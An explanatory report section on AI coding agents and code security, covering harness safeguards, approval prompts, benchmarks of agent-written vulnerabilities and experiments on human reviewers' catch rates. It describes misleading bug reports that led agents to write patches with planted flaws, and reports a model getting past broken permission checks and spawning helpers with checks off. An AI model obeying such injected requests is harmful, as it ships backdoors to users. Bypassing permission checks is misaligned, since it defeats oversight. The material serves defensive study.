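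The harness should also prevent the agent from changing its own settings and instruction files, since attackers can use those files to turn off the other protections. A written rule against such changes is weaker, because the agent may not follow it and the harness may drop it when shortening the earlier text in a long session.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Most harnesses can ask the developer for approval before running a command, but there is little direct evidence on how carefully developers read these requests. The 2025 experiment on rule files used automatic approval because its researchers considered that setting common among developers who want to work faster. Zhu and colleagues also let their agents act freely, so neither study shows how many attacks a person would have stopped. Dziemian and colleagues argue that an agent's logs are too long for people to check effectively,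 but did not test this.

Approval can also come too late or not at all. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the project. A flaw in older versions of Cursor let some commands bypass the list of permitted commands, even when that list was empty.

Careful reading would not have been enough in the 0DIN case either, because the set-up command looked routine, matched the project's instructions and gave no sign of what it was about to download. A useful prompt has to show what an action will do, such as connect to an unfamiliar address or install a new package. It should also appear rarely enough that people still pay attention. Zhu and colleagues suggest a light automatic check for ordinary edits and a stronger one before the agent runs configuration or test files.

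The harness has to enforce these decisions, because a model may work around them even without an attacker. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, got past broken permission checks or started helper agents with the checks switched off. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

None of these protections checks the code that the agent returns. A developer who has isolated the agent perfectly will still copy the finished work out of the sandbox, along with any vulnerability in it.

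## When an agent writes vulnerable code

An agent can write a vulnerability without running an unapproved command or contacting an unfamiliar address. It only has to edit files, which the harness allows because that is the agent's job.

### A request treated as a specification

The invented upload report combined a real bug with a harmful requirement that sounded like routine guidance. An agent that treats such a report as a specification implements the harmful requirement along with the fix. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* showed that an issue filed by an outsider could lead GitHub's Copilot agent to propose a change containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

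Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, measured how often such requests succeed. They took 150 real bug reports, mostly from Python projects, and had an AI model write five misleading versions of each. Every version kept the original bug but also asked for a small helper function with a serious weakness. Depending on the version, the helper would run commands supplied from outside, load untrusted data unsafely, write files wherever an outsider chose, stall on a slow calculation or protect sensitive values with an outdated method. They assumed that the attacker could only write the bug report and didn't know which agent would read it.

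The researchers gave the 750 issues to a small repair agent running each of three models:

| Model | Wrote the flaw | Passed the project's tests | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 81.7% | 63.5% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.2% | 72.9% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 76.3% | 64.1% | 48.5% |

On average, 51.7% of the attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. A vulnerable helper counted only if the program called it. The extra request barely affected the repairs. GPT-5-Mini even fixed more bugs from the misleading reports than from the originals (63.5% versus 55.3%), perhaps because the misleading reports contained more detailed guidance.

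Trad and colleagues tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the 206 issues where the attack had worked on all three other models. It wrote a vulnerable patch that passed the tests in 85.4% of them, or about 176 issues. The attack would therefore succeed on at least 23% of all 750 issues, even if it failed on every issue outside the 206. The researchers suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely, but this test can't establish that because it included only the attacks that had worked best on the other models.

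These issues were also unusually persuasive, because the attacking model kept rewriting each one until it worked on a trial agent. An older set of misleading issues succeeded only 18.8–26.4% of the time against the same three models. The planted helpers took their dangerous input from environment variables, which normally only the person running the program can change, so an outsider would often need some other access before exploiting the flaw. The experiment is good evidence that agents write unsafe code on request, but it doesn't show that a stranger could break into half of the resulting programs.

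### Vulnerabilities without an attacker

Agents also write vulnerable code when nobody is misleading them. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared AI patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues with the developers' own fixes. They found 135 new vulnerabilities in patches by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and 12 in the developers' fixes. Llama 3.3 still introduced less than one vulnerability per hundred issues. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the more recent GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two.

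Four agent systems introduced 44, 4, 3 and 2 vulnerabilities on that smaller set. OpenHands introduced the 44, including 35 while working on three issues, and one of its patches ran to more than 500,000 lines. The comparison somewhat favours the developers, because projects had already accepted their fixes, whereas nobody had reviewed the AI patches.

Agents look much worse on the newest benchmark. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent rewrites code that once contained a vulnerability, using a description that never mentions security. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models. Its code worked in 91.1% of tasks, but both worked and was secure in only 25.1% of them. The other five models wrote working, secure code in 16.4–24.7% of tasks.

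Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point.

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between these results. Wu and colleagues chose tasks where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured difficult ones, so their figures don't describe everyday programming. On 48 other tasks, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced working, secure code 86.7% of the time, and 87.9% when the prompt asked for security.

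Insecure code already in a project can also make agents more likely to write vulnerable code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications that didn't depend on the insecure code nearby.

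*PRECEPT* (2026) reports that agents often reintroduce the same type of vulnerability in later sessions, even after one instance has been fixed. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to check vulnerable code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. But no agent mentioned the flaw unprompted in more than 11.8% of cases.

A developer working with an AI assistant may not notice vulnerabilities either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. On the harder task, 91% of those using Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those working without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

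The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Developers said that the solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments. The standard for a secure solution was demanding, because it had to avoid every misuse on the researchers' list, but some of the omissions were serious. In the task that required a secure connection, nobody checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated the server.

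### Planted and accidental flaws look alike

In one issue from the study by Sajadi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was asked to improve password hashing, the process that scrambles passwords before a program stores them. It added a check that used MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords much easier to recover. This flaw was accidental, while Trad and colleagues planted weak hashing on purpose, but a reviewer would see the same poor choice in either case. Both the planted and the accidental flaws also include running outside commands, loading untrusted data and writing to unsafe file locations.

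Knowing which agent wrote a vulnerability doesn't show whether it was a mistake or the result of an attack, because the same agent may write both kinds. Evidence of an attack is more likely to be in the issue than in the code, and the issue may look ordinary. Trad and colleagues examined 600 cases in which AI judges missed an attack despite seeing both the issue and the patch. In 359 of them, the judge accepted the unsafe part as a normal fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an open statement of malicious intent, and in 19 it treated the flaw as poor engineering.

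It hardly matters to a program's users whether an attacker requested a flaw or an agent introduced it by mistake, because a weak password check exposes the same accounts either way. However, an attacker who planted a flaw knows where it is from the start, while an accidental one may go unnoticed for years. Maintainers have more reason to care about the origin, since a planted flaw should prompt them to examine other contributions from the account that submitted it. But they can't wait for proof of intent before rejecting unsafe code. Sun and colleagues point out that agents can copy an existing flaw into new code regardless of how it originated.

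### What makes a vulnerability subtle

A vulnerability is subtle if a competent reviewer cannot recognise it from the changed lines alone. The reviewer also has to know about the rest of the program, the rules it should enforce or the ways an attacker might use it. The more of this knowledge the reviewer needs, the subtler the vulnerability. A subtle vulnerability doesn't have to be small or buried in complicated code.

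A password typed directly into the code is easy to spot because the line itself shows the problem. Weak hashing is subtler. It may be harmless for finding duplicate files but dangerous for protecting passwords, so the reviewer has to know what the hash is for. A missing permission check can be subtler still, because the reviewer has to know who should have access. A new colleague could miss an omission that the person who wrote the access rules might notice at once.

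AI models have similar difficulty when they write code. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, they produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the necessary check usually belongs right beside the code that needs it. The rate was 2.4% when a server had to refuse requests to certain destinations, and 0.7% when a program had to withhold certain information. A general reminder to write secure code did little to improve the last two rates.

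One task involved a program that fetched files at a user's request. The real fix added a single check that the file was inside a permitted folder. All six models left out this check, and the task description didn't mention it.

### The invoice example

A standard teaching example involves an online shop whose customers can log in and open their invoices. Suppose an agent writes this function:

```python
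def get_invoice(number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    return invoice
```

The function finds an invoice by its number and returns it, but never checks that the invoice belongs to the person asking. If the shop numbers its invoices in sequence, a customer can change the number in a request and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The safe version has one more line:

```python
def get_invoice(number):
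    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    check_owner(invoice, current_user())
    return invoice
```

The new line stops the function with an error if the invoice belongs to someone else.

Every line of the unsafe version does what it should. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know that customers may see only their own invoices and notice that the line enforcing this is missing. The reviewer also has to know whether another part of the program already enforces that rule, in which case the shorter function could be safe. The reviewer of the invented upload fix had more evidence, because that pull request showed the permission check being deleted, whereas here the check never existed and no line in the change looks suspicious.

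Suppose invoice 1041 belongs to Alice, and Bob is another customer. Three tests give these results:

| Test | Correct result | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice opens invoice 1041 | The invoice appears | Pass | Pass |
| Alice opens a number that doesn't exist | An error appears | Pass | Pass |
| Bob opens invoice 1041 | The program refuses | Fail | Pass |

The two tests with Alice are ordinary tests, which check that the feature does what its users want. Together they run every line of the unsafe function, so a coverage report would show 100%. Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests execute, so it can't show that a line is missing.

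Bob's attempt is a security test, because it tries something that the program should refuse. The test needs only a second user, but someone has to think of it, and agents that write their own tests may not. In one task set by Wu and colleagues, Kimi K3 wrote a program for importing files and tested it with 33 checks, none of which used a malicious file. The program passed all 14 of the benchmark's ordinary tests but failed all four security tests.

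The benchmark also includes seven real vulnerabilities of the same type as the invoice flaw, in which a user reaches someone else's data by changing an identifier. Across the six models, 98.4% of attempts at these tasks produced working code, but only 19.8% produced code that was also secure. A team that ran only ordinary tests would therefore have accepted most of the attempts.

### What static analysis can detect

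Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Some look for known dangerous patterns, such as a call that runs text as a command. Others trace data that enters the program from outside and raise an alert if it reaches a dangerous operation without a suitable check.

Neither method is likely to find the invoice flaw. Looking up a record by its number is normal, and a properly written lookup prevents the number from altering the database command. The tool has no information about who may see an invoice. A team could add its own rule that every function returning an invoice must call *check_owner*. The tool would then report any missing call, but it still couldn't verify that *check_owner* applied the right policy.

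Static analysis works better on flaws with a recognisable form, but it misses many of those too. Trad and colleagues ran two common tools on the patches that passed the tests but contained a planted flaw. Semgrep flagged 31.6–39.6% of them, depending on which model wrote the patch, and Bandit flagged 10.4–13.2%. Semgrep was better at finding helpers that ran commands or loaded untrusted data than those that wrote to unsafe locations or stalled the program.

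The tools also raise many alerts that don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability. Sajadi and colleagues ran three of them on Llama 3.3's patches and got 1,440 alerts. They kept the 185 in files that at least two tools had flagged, checked them by hand and confirmed 135. For the developers' fixes, 1,398 alerts led to 12 confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of the discarded alerts may have been real. The study also counted only flaws that the tools had flagged, so it would have missed most flaws like the one in the invoice function, and its low totals don't show that such flaws are rare.

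A failed security test is stronger evidence than an alert because it shows that the attack works, but a pass shows only that one attempt failed. The shop might have another function that emails invoices or exports them to a spreadsheet, and Bob's test wouldn't cover that function. The team could run a second-user test on every function that returns customer data. It would first have to write down who may see what, including exceptions such as an accountant who handles several customers' invoices. A reviewer could then check new code against the same rules.

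## Experiments on human reviewers

A function like the one that returns any customer's invoice can pass its ordinary tests and escape static analysis, so the reviewer may be the last person able to stop it. To measure how often reviewers catch such flaws, researchers plant a vulnerability in code, or choose code with known ones, then ask developers to review it and count how many report the problem. In two such experiments, the share of reviewers who found a given flaw without any hint about security ranged from 3% to 65%.

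### Security reviews of a small web application

In an early experiment, published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application, Anchor CMS. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection; cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser; and cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the visitor never intended. None of the developers found all seven.

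More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of a reviewer's success may come simply from flagging more code. A project that relies on such a reviewer also has to spend time checking false alarms.

### A flaw with a familiar attack

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers find a flaw more easily when the code resembles a well-known attack. The 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to Java code for managing employees' holidays. The instructions didn't mention security.

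The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions of a program. In one, the program inserted an employee number typed by the user directly into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. In the other, employees could buy extra days of holiday, but the program never checked that the number of days was positive, so an employee who entered minus five would receive money instead of paying it. Both flaws arise because the program uses what a user types without checking it, and a simple check would fix either.

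After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Negative quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

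Textbooks illustrate SQL injection with almost exactly the line of code that the reviewers saw, so the reviewers only had to recognise it. Those who found it most often said they did so because the flaw is common and easy to notice. The quantity flaw is in an ordinary multiplication, and to see it a reviewer has to think of the attack by asking what happens if the number is negative. Those who found this flaw mostly said that they routinely check what users can enter.

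The comparison involves only one flaw of each sort, and SQL injection is also the better known of the two. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing an attack in the code from the effect of having heard of it before. Either way, a flaw without a familiar attack is much easier for a reviewer to miss.

The second look shows that some reviewers could have found the flaw the first time. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it after the warning, and most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the quantity flaw, which only seven of the remaining 52 reviewers found. Everyone who looked again had received the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the code twice.

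Altogether, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in front of them, even when they knew that there was one.

### The effect of asking for a security review

The warning in 2021 came after the first review. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking for a security review at the start helps. Its 150 participants received a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5, which is outdated.

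The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One received ordinary review instructions. The other three also learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those three groups also had to work through a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
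| Security review | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security review with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security review with a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write in their abstract that asking for a security review increased the probability of detection eight times. Their results section makes clear that the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If *p* is the probability of finding a flaw, then

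odds = p / (1 − p)

The 33 ordinary reviewers each had two flaws to find, and they succeeded in 8 of 66 chances, or 12%. The other three groups together succeeded in 127 of 234, or 54%. The odds of finding a flaw were 8 to 58 (about 0.14) for the ordinary reviewers and 127 to 107 (about 1.19) for the other groups, which is between eight and nine times higher. The probability was about four and a half times higher. The 2021 paper's statement that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection is also a ratio of odds, and the probability in that case roughly tripled.

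The share of flaws that reviewers miss matters most to a project's users, and the request cut it from 88% to 46%. Suppose again that the hostile text always reaches the agent and that the agent obeys one time in ten. Under the formula for merged vulnerable code, the chance of merging a flaw would then fall from 8.8% to 4.6% per attempt. That is a large reduction for a short instruction, but reviewers still missed almost half of the flaws.

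### Why the checklists added so little

Braz and colleagues based their checklists on one from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. The general version had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the change, while the tailored version had seven, all relevant. Both included questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities, and the website warned participants who left any question unanswered. Even so, neither checklist produced a significant improvement over the request for a security review alone.

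The participants' comments suggest several reasons. Some had noticed the flaw before they reached the relevant question. A few read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Others read the question but didn't know the answer. Asking whether the program uses a strong method for protecting passwords doesn't help someone who believes that MD5 is strong, and one participant had judged it "a good choice".

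Of the 76 participants who had a checklist, 32 called it useful, and several described going back to a line they had skipped. But ten said they could have found the vulnerabilities without it.

These comments explain individual cases, but the experiment did not test any of the explanations. Everyone who received a checklist was also asked for a security review, so a checklist alone might still help a team whose reviewers otherwise never think about security. The groups may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

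### Causes of missed vulnerabilities

The best-supported cause of missed vulnerabilities is that reviewers concentrate on whether the code works and is well written. The 2022 experiment assigned the security request at random, so the large difference between the groups is strong evidence that attention matters. The participants' explanations fit this. Ordinary reviewers who missed the logged password most often said they had been looking at something other than security. This reason came up nine times among them, and once among those who received only the security request.

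The 2021 experiment supports another explanation, that reviewers have no attack in mind. The warning drew reviewers' attention to security, but most who looked at the holiday calculation still couldn't think of a way to abuse it.

Lack of knowledge is also a likely cause, although neither experiment varied what people knew. It was the main reason reviewers gave for overlooking MD5, both among ordinary reviewers (ten mentions) and among those who received only a request to look for security problems (seven), which couldn't give them knowledge they lacked.

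The knowledge that helps reviewers may be quite specific. The only ordinary reviewer who found the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff emails about this mistake. General experience seems to matter less. In the 2021 experiment, years of professional development had no significant effect, but people who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, did better. In the 2022 experiment, how often people reviewed code made no significant difference.

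Several other explanations are plausible but have weaker support:

- **Distraction by another bug.** The 2021 change also contained an ordinary bug, and eight people who missed the quantity flaw said that they had taken this bug for the vulnerability. But finding the bug had no significant relationship with finding or missing the vulnerability.
- **Time and interruptions.** In 2022, people who spent longer on the review and had fewer interruptions were more likely to find the logged password. The researchers did not assign the time or the interruptions, so more careful people may simply have taken longer.
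- **Belief that security is someone else's job.** Three of the ordinary reviewers in 2022 gave this reason for missing MD5. PortSwigger's *The road to DevSecOps isn’t always the smoothest* describes interviews with ten developers and a survey of 182 others, which found that security was "not a priority during review" and that assumptions about the application may lead developers to disregard it. These are people's own accounts, not measurements of what they missed.
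- **Habits formed by AI assistants.** *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) raises the possibility that these tools change how developers think about security when they review code. It compares developers who learned their trade before, during and after the arrival of AI tools, but such groups also differ in age and experience.
- **Patches that are nearly right.** Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2022), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, predicted that reviewers would accept partly correct security fixes as often as fully correct ones. This was a hypothesis for a planned experiment, not a result.

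### How much additional reviewers help

If one reviewer is likely to miss a flaw, a project can ask several. Suppose that each reviewer has the same probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that they work independently. The flaw survives only if all *n* reviewers miss it, so

P(at least one finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer independently finds a flaw with probability *p* = 0.2, at least one of ten reviewers would find it with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But an average catch rate of 0.2 could also come from a mixture of easy and hard flaws. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw in the easy half and no chance of finding those in the hard half. One reviewer would still find 20% of the flaws on average, but ten would together find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50%.

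| Reviewers | Every flaw has a 20% chance | Half have a 40% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

In the mixed case, the first few reviewers find most of the easy flaws, and later ones can find almost nothing more. An average catch rate is therefore not enough to work out how many reviewers a project needs.

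The 2022 results show the same effect with real flaws. At the catch rates for ordinary reviewers, a group of ten chosen at random would have about a 91% chance of finding MD5 but only a 26% chance of finding the logged password, an average of about 59% across the two flaws. Applying the average catch rate of 12% to both flaws would give 73%.

Two reviewers who had received the security request would find the logged password about 71% of the time, so changing the instructions may help more than adding eight people. However, the rate for ordinary reviewers is very rough because only one of 33 found the password. The true rate could be as high as about 16%, in which case ten ordinary reviewers would do better than the two.

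According to the 2022 paper, Edmundson and colleagues concluded that manual security review could be expensive and impractical because a project needs several people to find a vulnerability. Nobody in their study caught all seven flaws, which fits that conclusion. An extra reviewer adds more when people miss different flaws than when they miss the same ones.

A university course offers some evidence that people overlook the same flaws. *Understanding the how and the why* (Fulton, Votipka and colleagues) followed 14 student teams that each built a program for controlling a smart home and then attacked the other teams' programs. The finished programs contained 80 distinct vulnerabilities, and no team exploited 19 of them, even though new discoveries earned extra points. Teams tended to go for obvious problems. Among the flaws that arose because a team misunderstood the security requirements,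 the unexploited ones required deeper knowledge to exploit. The teams could choose what to attack, so some of the 19 may have gone unexploited because few people looked at them.

Reviewers in the same company are also less independent than strangers in an online experiment. They may have had the same training and may make the same assumptions about which part of the program checks permissions. If the second reviewer reads the first one's comments, both may focus on the same lines.

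*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) found that an AI system's comments influence where human reviewers look. In the experiment, 29 developers reviewed small programs, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. Developers given the AI review kept 89% of its points on average and looked mainly at the places it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than those who worked alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Most of the 48 planted problems concerned quality, such as duplicated code, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A better AI reviewer would point people to more useful places, but they might still neglect the rest of the change.

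A project could keep reviews independent by asking reviewers to record their findings before reading anyone else's. It could also give reviewers different tasks, such as having one check the feature and another look for ways to abuse it. The experiments tested neither arrangement, though the second follows naturally from the finding that people miss what they aren't looking for.

### Reviewing code attributed to AI

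Developers might be more suspicious of code if they know that an AI system wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to test whether this changes how they read. Their 32 participants, from 20 organisations, each reviewed four Python files of roughly 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how they read it came from the label rather than the code.

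Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially complicated ones. They spent about 5 more seconds (a third longer) on one six-line passage and about 15 more seconds (60% longer) on one 25-line passage. People's eyes make shorter jumps between resting points when they read line by line than when they skim, but the length of these jumps did not change. By this measure, participants were no more thorough with the labelled code, although many said that they had been.

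Khojah and colleagues found a change in attention, but they deliberately didn't measure who found the faults planted in the files. They mention earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have some value.

The label also changed what some people looked for. Twenty participants reported using the same criteria for all the code, and the other 12 adjusted theirs. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer who checks mainly for style could easily overlook a missing permission check.

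Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. This is sensible when the prompt can be trusted, but it could backfire if an attacker has influenced it. In the invented upload case, the bug report included a request to remove the permission check, so a reviewer who compared the change with the report would find that they matched. Khojah and colleagues did not test misleading prompts, but their result suggests that reviewers need to check whether a requirement is safe as well as whether the code meets it.

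*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., 2026) examines how people choose between fixes. The researchers showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities, each with two patches that passed the relevant tests. Participants picked the patch they thought was better and explained why. AI models had written both patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them change their choices.

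Some participants switched to the patch that they now believed a person had written, and a few admitted the bias. Most ignored the information about authorship. Apart from correctness, participants preferred patches that had a clear explanation of the fix, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install.

A patch like the one in the invented upload case can satisfy all of these preferences. Iannone and colleagues measured which patch people preferred, not whether they could spot a hidden flaw, so the experiment can't show how often such a patch would succeed. But it gives little reason to expect that labeling patches as AI-written would protect a project by itself.

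### From short tasks to professional review

The catch rates come from people reviewing unfamiliar code on a website, with little at stake. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, a charity received five dollars for each completed session. The participants couldn't ask the code's author questions or draw on months of work with the program. The 2021 paper acknowledges that a maintainer of a real project, who will have to deal with the consequences, may be more careful.

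In other ways, the tasks were easier than professional review. Each change was short and, unlike the invoice function, contained everything the reviewer needed to recognise the flaw. Real changes can be much longer or mix several purposes, which Braz and colleagues expect to make review harder.

The people who finished may not be typical. In the 2022 experiment, 150 of the 522 people who opened it provided usable results, and in the 2021 experiment, 146 of 472 did. Those who stayed to the end were probably more interested in code review than those who left.

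These influences work in opposite directions, so a rate such as 12% or 54% may not hold for a company's reviewers. The difference between the groups is more likely to hold, because both faced the same artificial conditions. Even so, the security request may become less effective in daily use. Each participant received it once, for a change that contained vulnerabilities. A maintainer who sees the same reminder on hundreds of harmless changes could start to ignore it. Braz and colleagues also measured only how often people found the two flaws, not how many false alarms the request produced.

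Braz and colleagues chose well-known types of flaw that a reviewer could reasonably discover, and two security engineers found both of the 2022 flaws before the experiment began. An attacker would want flaws that reviewers are unlikely to discover. The negative quantity is the flaw in these experiments most like a missing permission check, because the code does its normal job and nothing in the line looks suspicious. Only 21% of reviewers found it unprompted, and most of the rest still missed it when they knew the change was vulnerable. Reviewers would probably find a flaw even less often if recognising it also required knowledge of code outside the change.

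## Code review in real projects

The experiments tested people on unfamiliar code, but researchers can also study how maintainers review their own projects. Many open-source projects keep a public record of each change, the reviewers' comments and the decision to merge. Researchers can search those records for vulnerabilities that reviewers stopped or let through.

### Projects that review more of their changes

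Thompson and Wagner compared 3,126 open-source projects by review coverage, the share of changes that somebody reviews. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a negative correlation, meaning that projects with higher coverage tended to have fewer security vulnerabilities.

One would expect this correlation if review prevents vulnerabilities, but it could have other explanations. A project that reviews nearly every change probably also has more maintainers and better tests. The comparison could also understate the benefit of review, because a careful project may look harder for old flaws and so report more of them. Nobody assigned the projects to review more or less, so the correlation can't show how many vulnerabilities a project would avoid by reviewing more of its code.

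### Why the records can't give a catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to count every vulnerability in the code that reviewers examined:

catch rate = caught ÷ (caught + missed but found later + missed and never found)

In an experiment the last term is zero, because the researchers know where the flaws are. In a real project nobody knows it.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops. They found 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a security flaw and 374 in which reviewers had approved a change later found to contain one. The first group makes up 58% of the 890 reviews, but this figure is not the rate at which reviewers catch security flaws.

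The researchers found the caught flaws by searching the comments on 404,878 reviews for words such as "overflow" and "password", then checking the matches by hand. They found the missed flaws by tracing each bug on the project's list of fixed security bugs back to the change that had introduced it. The word search overlooks concerns that reviewers phrased differently, and the bug list leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. If another 374 missed flaws were still undiscovered, the share caught would fall from 58% to 41%.

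### What Chromium OS reviewers caught and missed

The records are more useful for comparing types of flaw. These are some of the types that Paul and colleagues counted:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Race condition (parts of a program interfere through bad timing) | 73 | 10 | 88% |
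| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Information or resources exposed to the wrong users | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Input used without a proper check | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Reviewers did well when a few lines of code were enough to reveal the problem, and badly when they had to follow data through the program or know who should have access. They missed access-control flaws far more often than they caught them. The missing permission check in the invented upload case and the invoice function that serves any customer are both flaws of this type.

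The way the researchers collected the flaws probably exaggerates these differences. A comment about a dangerous function is likely to contain one of the search words, and a harmless use of such a function may never reach the list of security bugs. But only a very large bias could turn 12% for access control into about 88%. The pattern also agrees with the experiments, in which reviewers found a textbook attack much more easily than a missing check on a quantity.

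Paul and colleagues also compared the two groups of reviews on 18 features of the change, the people and the process. The odds of catching a flaw were about 4.6 times as high when the change was a bug fix. They were lower when the change was spread over many directories, and higher when the reviewer had often reviewed the same file before. But people who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or rushed, or that security takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach.

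The result for bug fixes may be less reassuring when an injected bug report prompts the fix, because the records mostly concern accidental flaws, not ones that an attacker chose because they are hard to spot.

### How rarely reviewers mention security

Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Di Biase and colleagues that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, concerned security. Zhao's team trained a classifier to search 373,824 reviews from popular GitHub projects in five programming languages and extracted 6,732 about security, or 1.8%. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined four projects from OpenStack, a cloud platform, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and found that only 614 of 432,585 comments, about 0.14%, identified a security flaw.

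These studies used different definitions and search methods, so they don't show that one project's reviewers care more than another's. A low share could also mean that few changes contain security flaws.

The survey of 182 developers mentioned earlier, from *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022), offers some evidence that reviewers seldom think about security unless reminded. When asked what problems they look for in a review, only nine developers mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Some of the 111 may have given the answer they thought was expected, but the gap resembles the experimental finding that asking reviewers to check security greatly increases the number of flaws they find.

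### After a reviewer raises a concern

A reviewer who notices a flaw still has to get it fixed. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened after reviewers noticed flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, and PHP, a programming language for websites. The researchers used software to rank 135,560 review comments by how likely they were to concern security, then read 6,146 of them. They looked for explicit mentions of an attack and for coding weaknesses, which are mistakes that can lead to a vulnerability. In an initial sample, reviewers raised these weaknesses at least 21 times as often as explicit vulnerabilities.

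Developers tried to fix the problem in 39–41% of cases. In another 30–36%, they acknowledged it but did not change the code during that review, sometimes because they planned a separate fix or couldn't agree on a solution. They settled 14–26% of the concerns through discussion, without a fix. In 6–9% of cases, the project merged the change with the discussion unresolved.

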